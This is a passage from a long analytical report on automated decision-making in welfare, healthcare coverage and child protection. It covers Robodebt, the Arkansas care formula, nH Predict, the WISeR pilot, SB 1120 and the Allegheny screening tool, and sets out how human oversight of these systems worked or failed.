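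The first settlement did little for people who had been harmed in ways other than losing money. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the A$112 million approved in June 2021 was for interest on the money taken and included legal costs. The claimants' lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission brought out new evidence. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives a total of A$548.5 million, including legal and administration costs.

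To get a share of the A$475 million, people had to register by answering a notice by 6 March 2026. About 125,000 did, for an average of A$3,800 each. About three times as many people had received refunds. The two groups may not match exactly, but the gap suggests that a process requiring people to come forward will miss many of them, even when it offers money.

### Australia's law on automated decisions

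Australian social security law already allowed computer programs to make decisions, so automation in itself did not make Robodebt unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a common legal framework for automation in its services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek a review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and outside experts could examine the rules. The Commission also proposed a body to audit automated decisions for fairness and ease of use.

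The government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, it committed only to consider drafting a framework for automated decision-making and setting up an auditor. It opened a consultation in November 2024, but no general statute had followed by the end of 2025. Parliament replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal with a new body in 2024.

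It also changed the Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the act, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. The woman in the example could have learned from such a policy that a program was checking her income, but not where the A$1,000 came from. The policy would not have stopped the department from demanding the debt.

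Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms better protect individual rights. He also sees some promise against system-wide harm, though this is untested, but argues that the reforms do little about its structural causes. Carney is a former member of the tribunal, and his earlier criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice. His assessment seems right for Robodebt, where officials ignored both legal advice and tribunal decisions.

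### The Arkansas care formula

Arkansas used its formula to allocate care rather than to recover money. Its ARChoices programme pays for aides who help disabled and older people at home with tasks such as washing and dressing. The programme is part of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person received. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information* says that the state began using an assessment called ArPath in 2013 to determine eligibility only. In January 2016, the state added a method called Resource Utilization Groups, which set the hours.

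Under this method, an assessor visits and enters the person's answers to a long questionnaire. A program then uses about 60 of the recorded symptoms, conditions and other details to place the person in a group expected to need similar amounts of care. Finally, a table gives the hours of care for that group. The nurse still visited but could no longer add hours for a need that the questionnaire had missed.

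The program sorts people into groups by how much care they are likely to use, and the state decides how many hours each group gets. Even a perfect classification therefore doesn't determine how much care is enough. If the state halved the hours for every group, the program would sort people exactly as before, but everyone would lose half their care.

In 2018 the journalist Colin Lecher described the case of Tammy Dobbs in The Verge. Dobbs had cerebral palsy, used a wheelchair, and relied on aides to get out of bed, use the toilet and eat. She had been receiving 56 hours of help a week. In 2016 an assessor entered her answers into a computer program, which reduced her help to 32 hours, although her condition had not improved. This 43% cut matches the average alleged by the people who sued the state, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

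Software mistakes caused some of the cuts. Lecher reported that the company that installed the software had used a version that didn't account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Even correct code could produce the wrong hours if an assessor answered a question too literally. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the foot was gone. A nurse with discretion over the hours would probably have seen that losing a foot doesn't reduce a person's need for help.

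### The Arkansas court cases

The courts mostly examined how the state had introduced and explained the formula. In 2016 federal judge D.P. Marshall considered the cases of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, after the state cut their care hours. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) lists the case among those in which agencies failed to give people due process, which normally means notice of a decision, the reasons for it and a chance to contest it before a human hearing officer.

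Seven people sued in a state court in January 2017. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017) describes their complaint that the state had hidden a "secret computer algorithm" from public input. The court temporarily stopped the state from applying the formula to them, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order. On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the state had not given adequate public notice and barred it from using the formula until it properly adopted a rule.

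The ban had little immediate effect because a legislative committee approved an emergency rule allowing the formula that same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). On 21 May, Griffen again ordered the state to stop using the formula. He later held it in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned the contempt order. The chief justice dissented, complaining that the department had presented no evidence to justify its emergency rule (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Justices overturn contempt of court order*).

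None of these rulings barred the state from ever using a formula to set care hours. The plaintiffs could therefore stop the formula without proving how many hours each person needed, which made their case easier. But the state could also restore the same formula by following the proper procedure.

### An unlawful rule and a badly built formula

| | Robodebt | Arkansas |
|---|---|---|
| Main fault | The rule used average income where the law required actual income | The software missed or miscoded some conditions, and the state gave inadequate notice |
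| Would better code have helped? | Only with the minor bugs | Yes, for people whose conditions it handled wrongly |
| What a person had to show | Earnings in each fortnight, up to five years back | That the hours were too few, without a clear account of how the program had set them |
| What forced a change | Cases in the Federal Court | Orders from federal and state courts |

A software tester who checked Robodebt against its instructions would have approved the averaging, because the program was supposed to average. The right person to stop it was a lawyer with the authority to refuse. In Arkansas, a tester could have entered the details of an imaginary patient with diabetes, then removed the diabetes and checked whether the result changed where it should have, which might have taken an afternoon. But the test would not have shown whether 32 hours was enough for Dobbs, which only someone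 who knew her daily routine could have judged.

### Cost and consistency

Australia automated to save money. It expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but The New Daily puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In its forecast, the government assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant a similar number of debts. It also did not account for earlier manual reviews, which had probably already recovered most of the money from the largest overpayments. The department then had to hire many temporary staff to deal with people who couldn't use the website.

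Cutting home care can be a false economy too. Legal Aid said that a nursing home would cost Arkansas up to six times as much. Suppose that home care costs one unit per person, and the state cuts it by 43% for 100 people. It saves 43 units. Each person who then has to move into a nursing home costs 6 units instead of 0.57, so the saving disappears once about eight people have moved, since

43 / (6 − 0.57) ≈ 7.9.

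Both inputs come from the plaintiffs, and a smaller price difference would raise the number. Even so, the state would have needed to count these moves before claiming a saving.

Consistency is a better argument for the formula. Two nurses may give different hours to two people with the same needs, and the person who asks more forcefully may get more. The federal Medicaid agency approved ARChoices on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool. When Griffen blocked the formula, Arkansas couldn't simply return the decision to the nurses, because an agency official wrote that the state "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

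But the formula gives consistent hours only when assessors enter the same answers. Two assessors can disagree about how much help a woman needs to get dressed, and she would then get different hours depending on who assessed her. A coding error, like the one involving cerebral palsy, also affects everyone with the condition, while a nurse who undercounts harms only the people she visits. To show that the formula was fairer, Arkansas would have had to compare its hours with those that several nurses recommended independently for the same people.

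The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper*, which uses Robodebt as its case study, argues that automated systems can make decisions more accurate and consistent when they are used in the right areas and managed properly. That is plausible for a task like adding up payslips, but Robodebt used automation to estimate income when it didn't have the payslips.

### Oversight from design to appeal

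Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who challenged the Arkansas formula, draws on that experience in his 2025 proposal with Hannah Quay-de la Vallee. The proposal is advocacy, based on existing research and a workshop with officials, experts and benefit recipients. De Liban and Quay-de la Vallee argue that the people who oversee a system need the power to change it, suspend it or shut it down, and that having someone approve each output isn't enough.

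Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban propose that this oversight start before the agency chooses a system, with the agency asking recipients and staff how the benefit works now and whether an algorithm suits the problem at all. Recipients and staff stay involved while the agency buys, builds and tests the system, before it gives final approval, and for as long as the system is in use. If recipients can't veto the system, they should have at least a formal power to get information from the agency and its contractors, according to the proposal. It also calls for the agency to pay participants and give them enough time, since the usual 30 days for public comment may be too short for a system that took years to build.

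For individual decisions, they suggest that caseworkers see the original information and perhaps make a preliminary judgment before the program shows its answer. They cite an experiment in which wrong advice influenced people less when they had judged the case first. The agency should also state whether a caseworker can replace the result or only adjust it slightly. Managers should investigate any sudden drop in overrides. If a tool keeps giving people with cerebral palsy too few hours of care, managers should correct the tool rather than expect caseworkers to fix each case.

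Recipients who appeal often have no lawyer and can't tell what they need to prove. Hearing officers may defer to the algorithm, or have no other standard to apply because the algorithm has replaced the old one. The right to a human hearing protects recipients much less if the officer can consult only the program's table. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to use appeals and customer-service calls to find faults in the system as well as to settle individual cases.

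These measures would probably have caught the Arkansas errors, since people with diabetes and the nurses who visited them had good reason to notice that the tool didn't account for the disease. They might not have stopped Robodebt, because senior officials already knew about the legal problem and could also have ignored a panel of recipients that had no veto.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that if an agency can't oversee the system in time and decisions are delayed, it should consider presuming in the applicant's favour. This would still work when an agency is unwilling to listen. Under the same principle, Robodebt could not have raised a debt until an officer had confirmed it. Some people would have kept money they owed, but the department would have had to prove the debt. The department would also have lost most of the expected savings in staff time. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban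 concede that oversight will probably offset some of the efficiency agencies hope for, and that nobody yet knows what training makes caseworkers good at catching errors.

### A Dutch caseworker with the final say

The Netherlands had its own benefits scandal, over childcare payments, and many Dutch cities now publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one register entry from an unnamed city. The entry describes Avola, a program that applies the written welfare rules to an applicant's data and recommends whether the person is eligible. A caseworker makes the final decision, a role that Robodebt had removed.

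The researchers interviewed or held workshops with eight people: four municipal staff, two from the ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Participants added missing people and procedures to a map of the system. The researchers then used a method from industrial safety engineering to work out how the system's safeguards could fail. In one scenario, a government database holds out-of-date information about an applicant, and Avola correctly applies the law to the wrong facts. The caseworker trusts the result because the program "implements the law", and the applicant loses a benefit they are legally entitled to.

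One participant suggested that agreeing with Avola might be easier under time pressure, because a caseworker who disagrees may have to write a justification for quality-control staff to check. Applicants' complaints go back to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city's own assessment of the tool said that nobody tracked its error rate, and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

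The failures in the study are hypothetical. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights. No caseworkers or applicants took part, so the study can't show how often caseworkers catch mistakes, but it does show that the city couldn't know this either. If Avola got 100 of 5,000 applications wrong and caseworkers corrected 50 of them, the city would see 50 overrides. It would see the same number if Avola had made only 50 errors and caseworkers had corrected them all. To distinguish the two cases, the city could have a second caseworker decide a random sample of applications from the original documents, without seeing Avola's answer or the first caseworker's decision.

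## Algorithms in Medicare coverage decisions

American health insurers that use software to review care say that a person makes the final decision. That claim is most disputed in Medicare, the federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals directly. In Medicare Advantage, private companies receive public money to insure each member, so they usually gain when they spend less on care. They often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. AcademyHealth (2026) reports that these companies made nearly 53 million such decisions in 2024, almost two per member. Traditional Medicare made about one for every 50 people.

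### How nH Predict estimates a stay

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020, developed it, and the dispute concerns its use for stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover with daily nursing or therapy. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), a group of patients and families describe the method. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of similar people in a database of six million. It then gives an expected length of stay and a target date for discharge.

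Suppose five past patients resemble a new one, and they stayed 12, 14, 16, 18 and 40 days. Their average stay is 20 days and the median is 16. If the new patient recovers like the fifth, who perhaps caught an infection, both estimates will be far too short. A database of six million makes the average more reliable, but individual patients still vary just as much. Past stays can also be misleading if some patients went home because their insurer stopped paying, since their short stays look like quick recoveries in the database.

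An estimate like this is still useful for planning. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes staff using it to arrange home care or order safety equipment before a patient leaves. A poor estimate does little harm in planning because staff can change the date.

### A target of 1%

The plaintiffs, relying on reporting by the medical news site STAT, allege that UnitedHealth told employees to keep stays within 1% of the length the program projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed those who deviated. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies both allegations.

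If the target applied to each patient, a 20-day estimate would leave a margin of 0.2 days, or less than five hours. Facilities count stays in whole days, so staff would have no room at all. The target might instead have applied to an employee's whole caseload. With 50 patients and an average estimate of 20 days, the employee could go over by

50 × 20 × 0.01 = 10 days.

One patient who needed 40 days instead of 20 would use twice that margin, and the employee would have to cut a total of 10 days from the other 49 patients' care to get back within it. Under either reading, the employee could approve another week for someone who couldn't yet climb the stairs at home, but would risk their job by doing so often. Arkansas removed its nurses' discretion by rule, whereas a target like this would formally leave employees their discretion but penalise them for using it.

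UnitedHealth describes a different process, in which care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that more care is necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, a doctor who reviews the patient's records without relying on nH Predict. The company has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. It says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates for a stay, but can choose other dates.

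Both accounts could be partly true. Suppose the program estimates 14 days for one woman and 21 for another with the same injury. A doctor who has never seen the estimate may then review the first woman's case a week earlier, and may end her coverage a week earlier. The doctor would make the decision, but the program would influence its timing. A target for coordinators would strengthen this effect, because they decide which cases go to a doctor.

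In February 2024 guidance, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told Medicare Advantage insurers that they could use software to predict a patient's length of stay but could not end care based on the prediction alone.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His estate sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, and other patients and families joined. They allege that UnitedHealth let the program override doctors and counted on most patients being too ill or too poorly informed to appeal. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the member's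 plan, and that the suit had no merit.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed, because UnitedHealth had told members in its own documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will therefore decide whether the company kept that promise. As in Arkansas, the plaintiffs may be able to win without proving how much care was enough, in this case how many days of rehabilitation Lokken needed.

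In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted the plaintiffs much of the evidence they wanted (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must produce documents about how the program was designed, whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgment, and how much money the company expected to save by buying naviHealth. It must also hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors, which could settle the argument over the 1% target. It doesn't have to disclose the program's data, rules or source code.

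The judge also cited a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company changed its reviewers and its software at the same time, so either change could have caused the increase.

The case was still at the evidence stage in late 2026. On 1 September the judge let UnitedHealth add a defence, although *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) had objected that it came more than a year late. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) also moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines. The earlier timetable, set in May by Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), gave the plaintiffs until 31 December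 to ask to represent all affected members and allowed a trial to begin around December 2027. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict denied anyone care.

### The disputed 90% error rate

The plaintiffs allege that the program has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that are overturned. They plead this "upon information and belief", meaning they think it is true but haven't yet proved it. UnitedHealth denies the allegation. Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't measure how often denials are wrong overall.

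The plaintiffs also say that about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would then appeal 20 and win 18. Nobody would have examined the other 9,980. If those were all correct, the share of wrong denials would be

18 / 10,000 = 0.18%.

If they were all wrong, it would be

(18 + 9,980) / 10,000 = 99.98%.

If a share *a* of denials is appealed and a share *r* of those appeals succeeds, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between *ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*). This range has width 1 − *a*, so a higher reversal rate raises both limits without narrowing the range.

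The 0.2% appeal rate is doubtful because it comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, whose members are mostly under 65. Federal data on Medicare Advantage give a much higher appeal rate. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

| Figures used | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
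|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken plaintiffs | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |

The lower limit for Medicare Advantage is about 307,000 denials in a year. Both ranges are based on the assumption that appeals are decided correctly. Some appeals succeed because a doctor sends a record that was missing from the original request, so the first reviewer may have acted reasonably. Some patients also lose appeals they should have won.

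Patients with stronger cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for denials as a whole. But someone recovering from a stroke with no family nearby may have an excellent case and be unable to appeal. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, federal investigators found that about 95% of appeals over skilled nursing care succeeded, and 97% when naviHealth had handled the request. Rates that high are a good reason to investigate naviHealth's denials, although they cover only the people who appealed.

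Random samples avoid this problem. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department had experts re-examine 250 prior-authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This figure is far below 90%, but it covers all kinds of treatment and isn't an estimate for nH Predict. Doctors could answer the plaintiffs' question in the same way by reviewing a random sample of UnitedHealth's denials, including those that nobody appealed.

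### WISeR

Traditional Medicare began testing wider prior authorisation in January 2026. CMS (2025) announced the test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, as a six-year programme against fraud, abuse and waste, including low-value care. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* lists 13 types of service under review, including spinal steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes for wounds, and kyphoplasty, an operation on fractured vertebrae.

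CMS assigned one technology company to each state: Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington. A doctor's office uploads the patient's records to the company's website. Software checks them against Medicare's rules and can approve a request by itself, but only a licensed clinician can recommend not paying. CMS says doctors get an answer within 72 hours.

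Letting software approve requests but requiring a clinician to sign refusals is sensible, because a wrong approval costs Medicare money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain. The weakness is that the software still decides which patients must wait for a human, and no clinician has to sign a delay.

The companies also have a financial interest in the result. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that CMS calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but this discourages wrong refusals only to the extent that people challenge them. If patients appealed 12% of refusals, as in Medicare Advantage, and doctors resubmitted no requests, a company would keep its payment for at least 88% of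 its wrong refusals.

### Results from the first six months

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of WISeR as a short research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* on 26 October 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that they used more than 310 million patient records from hospitals and clinics nationwide. They counted the monthly visits in each state at which patients received a listed service, then compared the change in the six pilot states from 2024–2025 to the first half of 2026 with the change elsewhere. If visits had fallen by 12% in the pilot states and 2% elsewhere, they would have attributed only the difference of 10 percentage points to WISeR.

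Spinal injections fell by about 110 visits a month per state relative to the rest of the country, or 15.0%. The other services fell by about 56 visits, or 19.5%. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports no real drop in services that CMS had planned to include but left out, so something else in those states is unlikely to have caused the declines.

The study doesn't show whether patients needed the missing care, as Neprash herself said. Injections were down roughly 21% in the first three months but only 9% in the next three, while other services were down 21% and then 18%. Clinics may have learned how to get injections approved, and some patients may have had theirs late instead of never. To judge the programme, researchers would need to follow the people who went without and find out whether they had more pain, took more painkillers or had surgery later.

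The companies' approval figures are even harder to interpret. Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, told reporters that doctors get an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. If the data supported 50 of 100 requests, the software would approve 44 at once, and the 88% figure wouldn't show what happened to the other 56. In Washington, one company approved only 47% of the requests it had decided by 30 March, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*. The other 53% could include a lot of waste, incomplete paperwork or serious mistakes.

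Individual cases suggest that at least some refusals were mistakes. CBS News reports that James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, wrote four times in a patient's records that the patient had no numbness, but the reviewer refused the operation because of numbness. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who had received spinal injections for years, spent ten hours on the road to get one. The University of Washington's medical system had nearly 100 patients waiting for injections because of WISeR delays. Doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled some of the reasons for refusals. Friese said he had not heard of this happening, and a tired human can also misread a record.

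The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes leaving coverage decisions to AI, sued for the programme's records in March 2026. Cohen's (2026) *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, written for EFF, summarises the first thousand or so pages and describes widespread delays, refusals and reports of harm to patients. Letters that came out in October show that CMS noticed problems early, challenging four of the six companies between January and March over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* says that the agency demanded information or plans to correct the faults.

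This was much quicker than in Robodebt, where officials ignored warnings for years. But CMS could see only that a company was answering late, not whether its refusals were right, and patients learned about the letters only because EFF went to court. Internal documents show that CMS plans to add services to the model. It also intends to exempt doctors with a good record, which would spare many patients an unnecessary wait.

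### The case for the reviews

Medicare pays for a lot of care that doesn't help. The Lown Institute's *Overuse costs Medicare billions. Will WISeR be the fix we need?* puts the 2022 cost of 31 low-value services at $5.8 billion and describes them as more likely to harm than help. Generations' *New CMS WISeR Model Revives Concerns of Prior Authorization and Artificial Intelligence* reports that CMS gave a range of $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion for the services in its WISeR pilot. The top of that range matches the figure for all 31 services, so it may overstate what WISeR could save, particularly since the pilot covers only six states.

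Spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, which the health department's inspector general called a major concern. A worsening of patients' wounds is unlikely to explain an increase that large. Federal advisers have also flagged kyphoplasty as overused, and an unnecessary operation exposes an older person to risk without any benefit. Without prior authorisation, Medicare often finds such cases too late to prevent the operation, though it can still recover the money.

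These are good reasons to check skin substitutes before paying for them, but weaker reasons to make Curry prove again that his injections help, especially since Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre in charge of WISeR, has said that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse. AcademyHealth finds that prior authorisation reliably reduces the use of the services it targets. Refusing people at random would also reduce use, so CMS needs to show that the pilot removes mainly unnecessary care.

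### Laws that require a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, also requires that a person make any refusal, but it specifies in more detail how that person must decide. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers may use software in their reviews, but the software may not rely only on data about groups of patients.

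| | WISeR | SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse care or payment | A licensed clinician | A licensed physician or a competent licensed professional |
| Protection against delay | An answer within 72 hours, which companies have often missed | Software may not delay care on medical-necessity grounds |
| Who employs or hires the reviewer | A company that earns more when Medicare pays fewer claims | An insurer that usually gains by spending less |
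| Minimum time for each case | None | None |

California's SB 1120 would forbid an insurer from ending rehabilitation solely because similar patients had gone home by day 16. But it covers only insurers that the state regulates, and federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage. Arizona and Texas have also passed laws against leaving coverage denials to software. Both states are in the federal WISeR pilot, but their laws apply to insurers they regulate, not to the pilot.

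A company can obey a rule like this and still give the clinician almost nothing to do. The insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to compare the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they didn't match, a doctor signed the refusal. In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients have sued. Cigna says the program speeds up payment for routine tests. It also says the program doesn't deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment, but patients may still get the bill.

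At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take

300,000 × 1.2 / 3,600 = 100 hours.

Reviewing the refusals at ten minutes each would take 50,000 hours, or the work of about 140 full-time doctors over the two months. An insurer that needs that many doctors may decide that many of the tests are cheap enough to pay for without review. A law could require insurers to report the average time their clinicians spend on a refusal. Staff might leave files open to raise the average, but regulators would at least notice if it were only a second.

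Reviewers need the right information as well as enough time. Webb's reviewer needed to see the notes that said "no numbness", because a summary might have reversed their meaning. Reviewers should be able to open the full record and call the treating doctor, preferably before they see the software's recommendation. For a patient in rehabilitation, the reviewer also needs to know about the patient's living situation. A man who can walk 20 metres may be ready to live with his daughter in a bungalow but not alone on the third floor.

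The reviewer also has to be free to disagree with the algorithm. An employer shouldn't judge clinicians by how closely they match an estimate or how many requests they refuse. CMS could pay the WISeR companies a flat fee for each decision, which would remove the reward for refusing, but they would earn most by deciding as fast as possible. It could avoid both problems by having independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of approvals and refusals, and basing part of the fee on how often the company was right. Neither the company nor its reviewers would know in advance which cases were in the sample, and a refusal could be re-examined even if nobody had the strength to appeal it.

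## Risk scores in child-protection screening

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, use a computer's prediction to help them decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county introduced the system, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. Staff can overrule its prediction and often do, whereas a Medicare reviewer may face consequences for disagreeing with an estimate. *AI Mismatches* (2025) points out that a needless investigation can end with a family unjustly separated, and a missed case can end with a child's death. The county has let outside researchers study its records, so there is unusually good evidence from real decisions on what people do when the tool is wrong.

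### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every report of child abuse, such as physical or sexual abuse. Most reports allege something else, often neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the county may dismiss those without investigating. A screener takes the call, searches the county's linked records for the people involved and recommends whether to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners running the risk-scoring tool only after they have made this recommendation. A supervisor then reads the report, including the score, and makes the final decision.

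The tool uses records on the children, their parents, other members of the household and the alleged perpetrators. These records include earlier child-protection reports, contact with the courts, the jail and other county systems, and the child's birth record (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). Race is not an input. For each child, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score originally covered 5% of the children, ranked by risk, so a child who scores 20 is in the top 5%, but removal may still be unlikely.

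The screener sees only the highest score in the household, which raises the scores of large families. Suppose each child has a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of three children would do so is

1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%.

The real effect is smaller because siblings share most of their records, but a family with more children still has more chances of a high score.

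Some scores also set a default decision. The county has changed the exact limits over time, and Rittenhouse and colleagues give these:

| Family | What the screener sees | Default | Departing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 18 to 20, with a child aged 16 or under | "High Risk Protocol", without a number | Investigate | A supervisor must explicitly approve |
| Score of 10 or less, with no child under 12 | "Low Risk Protocol", without a number | Don't investigate | Needs no supervisor approval |
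| All others | A number from 1 to 20 | None | Not applicable |

The first version, which the county used until late 2018, also predicted whether someone would report a child again and showed the higher of the two scores. It labelled families "mandatory screen-in" if a child scored at least 18 for removal, but supervisors could override this label too.

If the county investigates, a caseworker from a regional office visits the home. That caseworker never sees the score, so it can't directly affect what they think of the family.

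### Removal and harm

The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". An account by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) more exactly describes the outcome as safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal. These outcomes are different, because a parent can hurt a child in secret without the child being removed, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home.

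The difference can make one group of families look more dangerous than another. Take 100 children whose families use public clinics and often meet the police, and another 100 whose families use private doctors. Suppose that parents seriously harm ten children in each group. In the first group, officials discover six of the ten and courts remove them, along with two children who were not in danger. In the second group, officials discover only two. The removal rates are

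(6 + 2) / 100 = 8% and 2 / 100 = 2%.

A model trained on removals would correctly learn that children in the first group are four times as likely to be removed. A supervisor who read the score as a risk of harm would be wrong, because the two groups have the same rate of harm. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix the problem, since the eight children in the second group whose harm went undiscovered would be recorded as safe.

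A high score can also help bring about the removal it predicts, because it makes an investigation more likely, and officials who investigate a family have more opportunities to find grounds for removal. Even an accurate estimate of the risk of harm would not settle whether to investigate, because the screener also needs to know whether an investigation would help. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener handle a report on a family with a long history of contact with public services. The tool gave a score of 20, but the screener wanted to dismiss the report because the child was already in custody.

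The county has a practical reason for using removal as its measure. Harm inside a home often goes unrecorded unless somebody reports it, whereas court orders are easy to count and a judge has examined the evidence. There is also some evidence that such a tool can reduce harm. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in a Colorado county, randomized workers' access to a similar score. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries, which don't depend on a judge's view of the parents.

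### The wrong scores of 2016 and 2017

For about its first year and a half, the Allegheny tool sometimes showed the wrong score. Faulty database queries returned zeros in place of some of the true values in a family's records, so the calculation could leave out a parent's earlier contact with a county service. Most of the resulting scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault as a natural experiment. Giving hotline workers false scores on purpose would be unethical, but here the researchers could recalculate the scores and compare them with those the workers had seen. They studied 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017 that the county was free to dismiss.

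Workers investigated 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that had the label by mistake. So they followed the wrong label more often than not, but less often than they followed the label in general. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, which slightly hides the difference. If a fifth of the labels were mistaken, the rate for the correct ones would be

(66 − 0.2 × 57) / 0.8 ≈ 68%.

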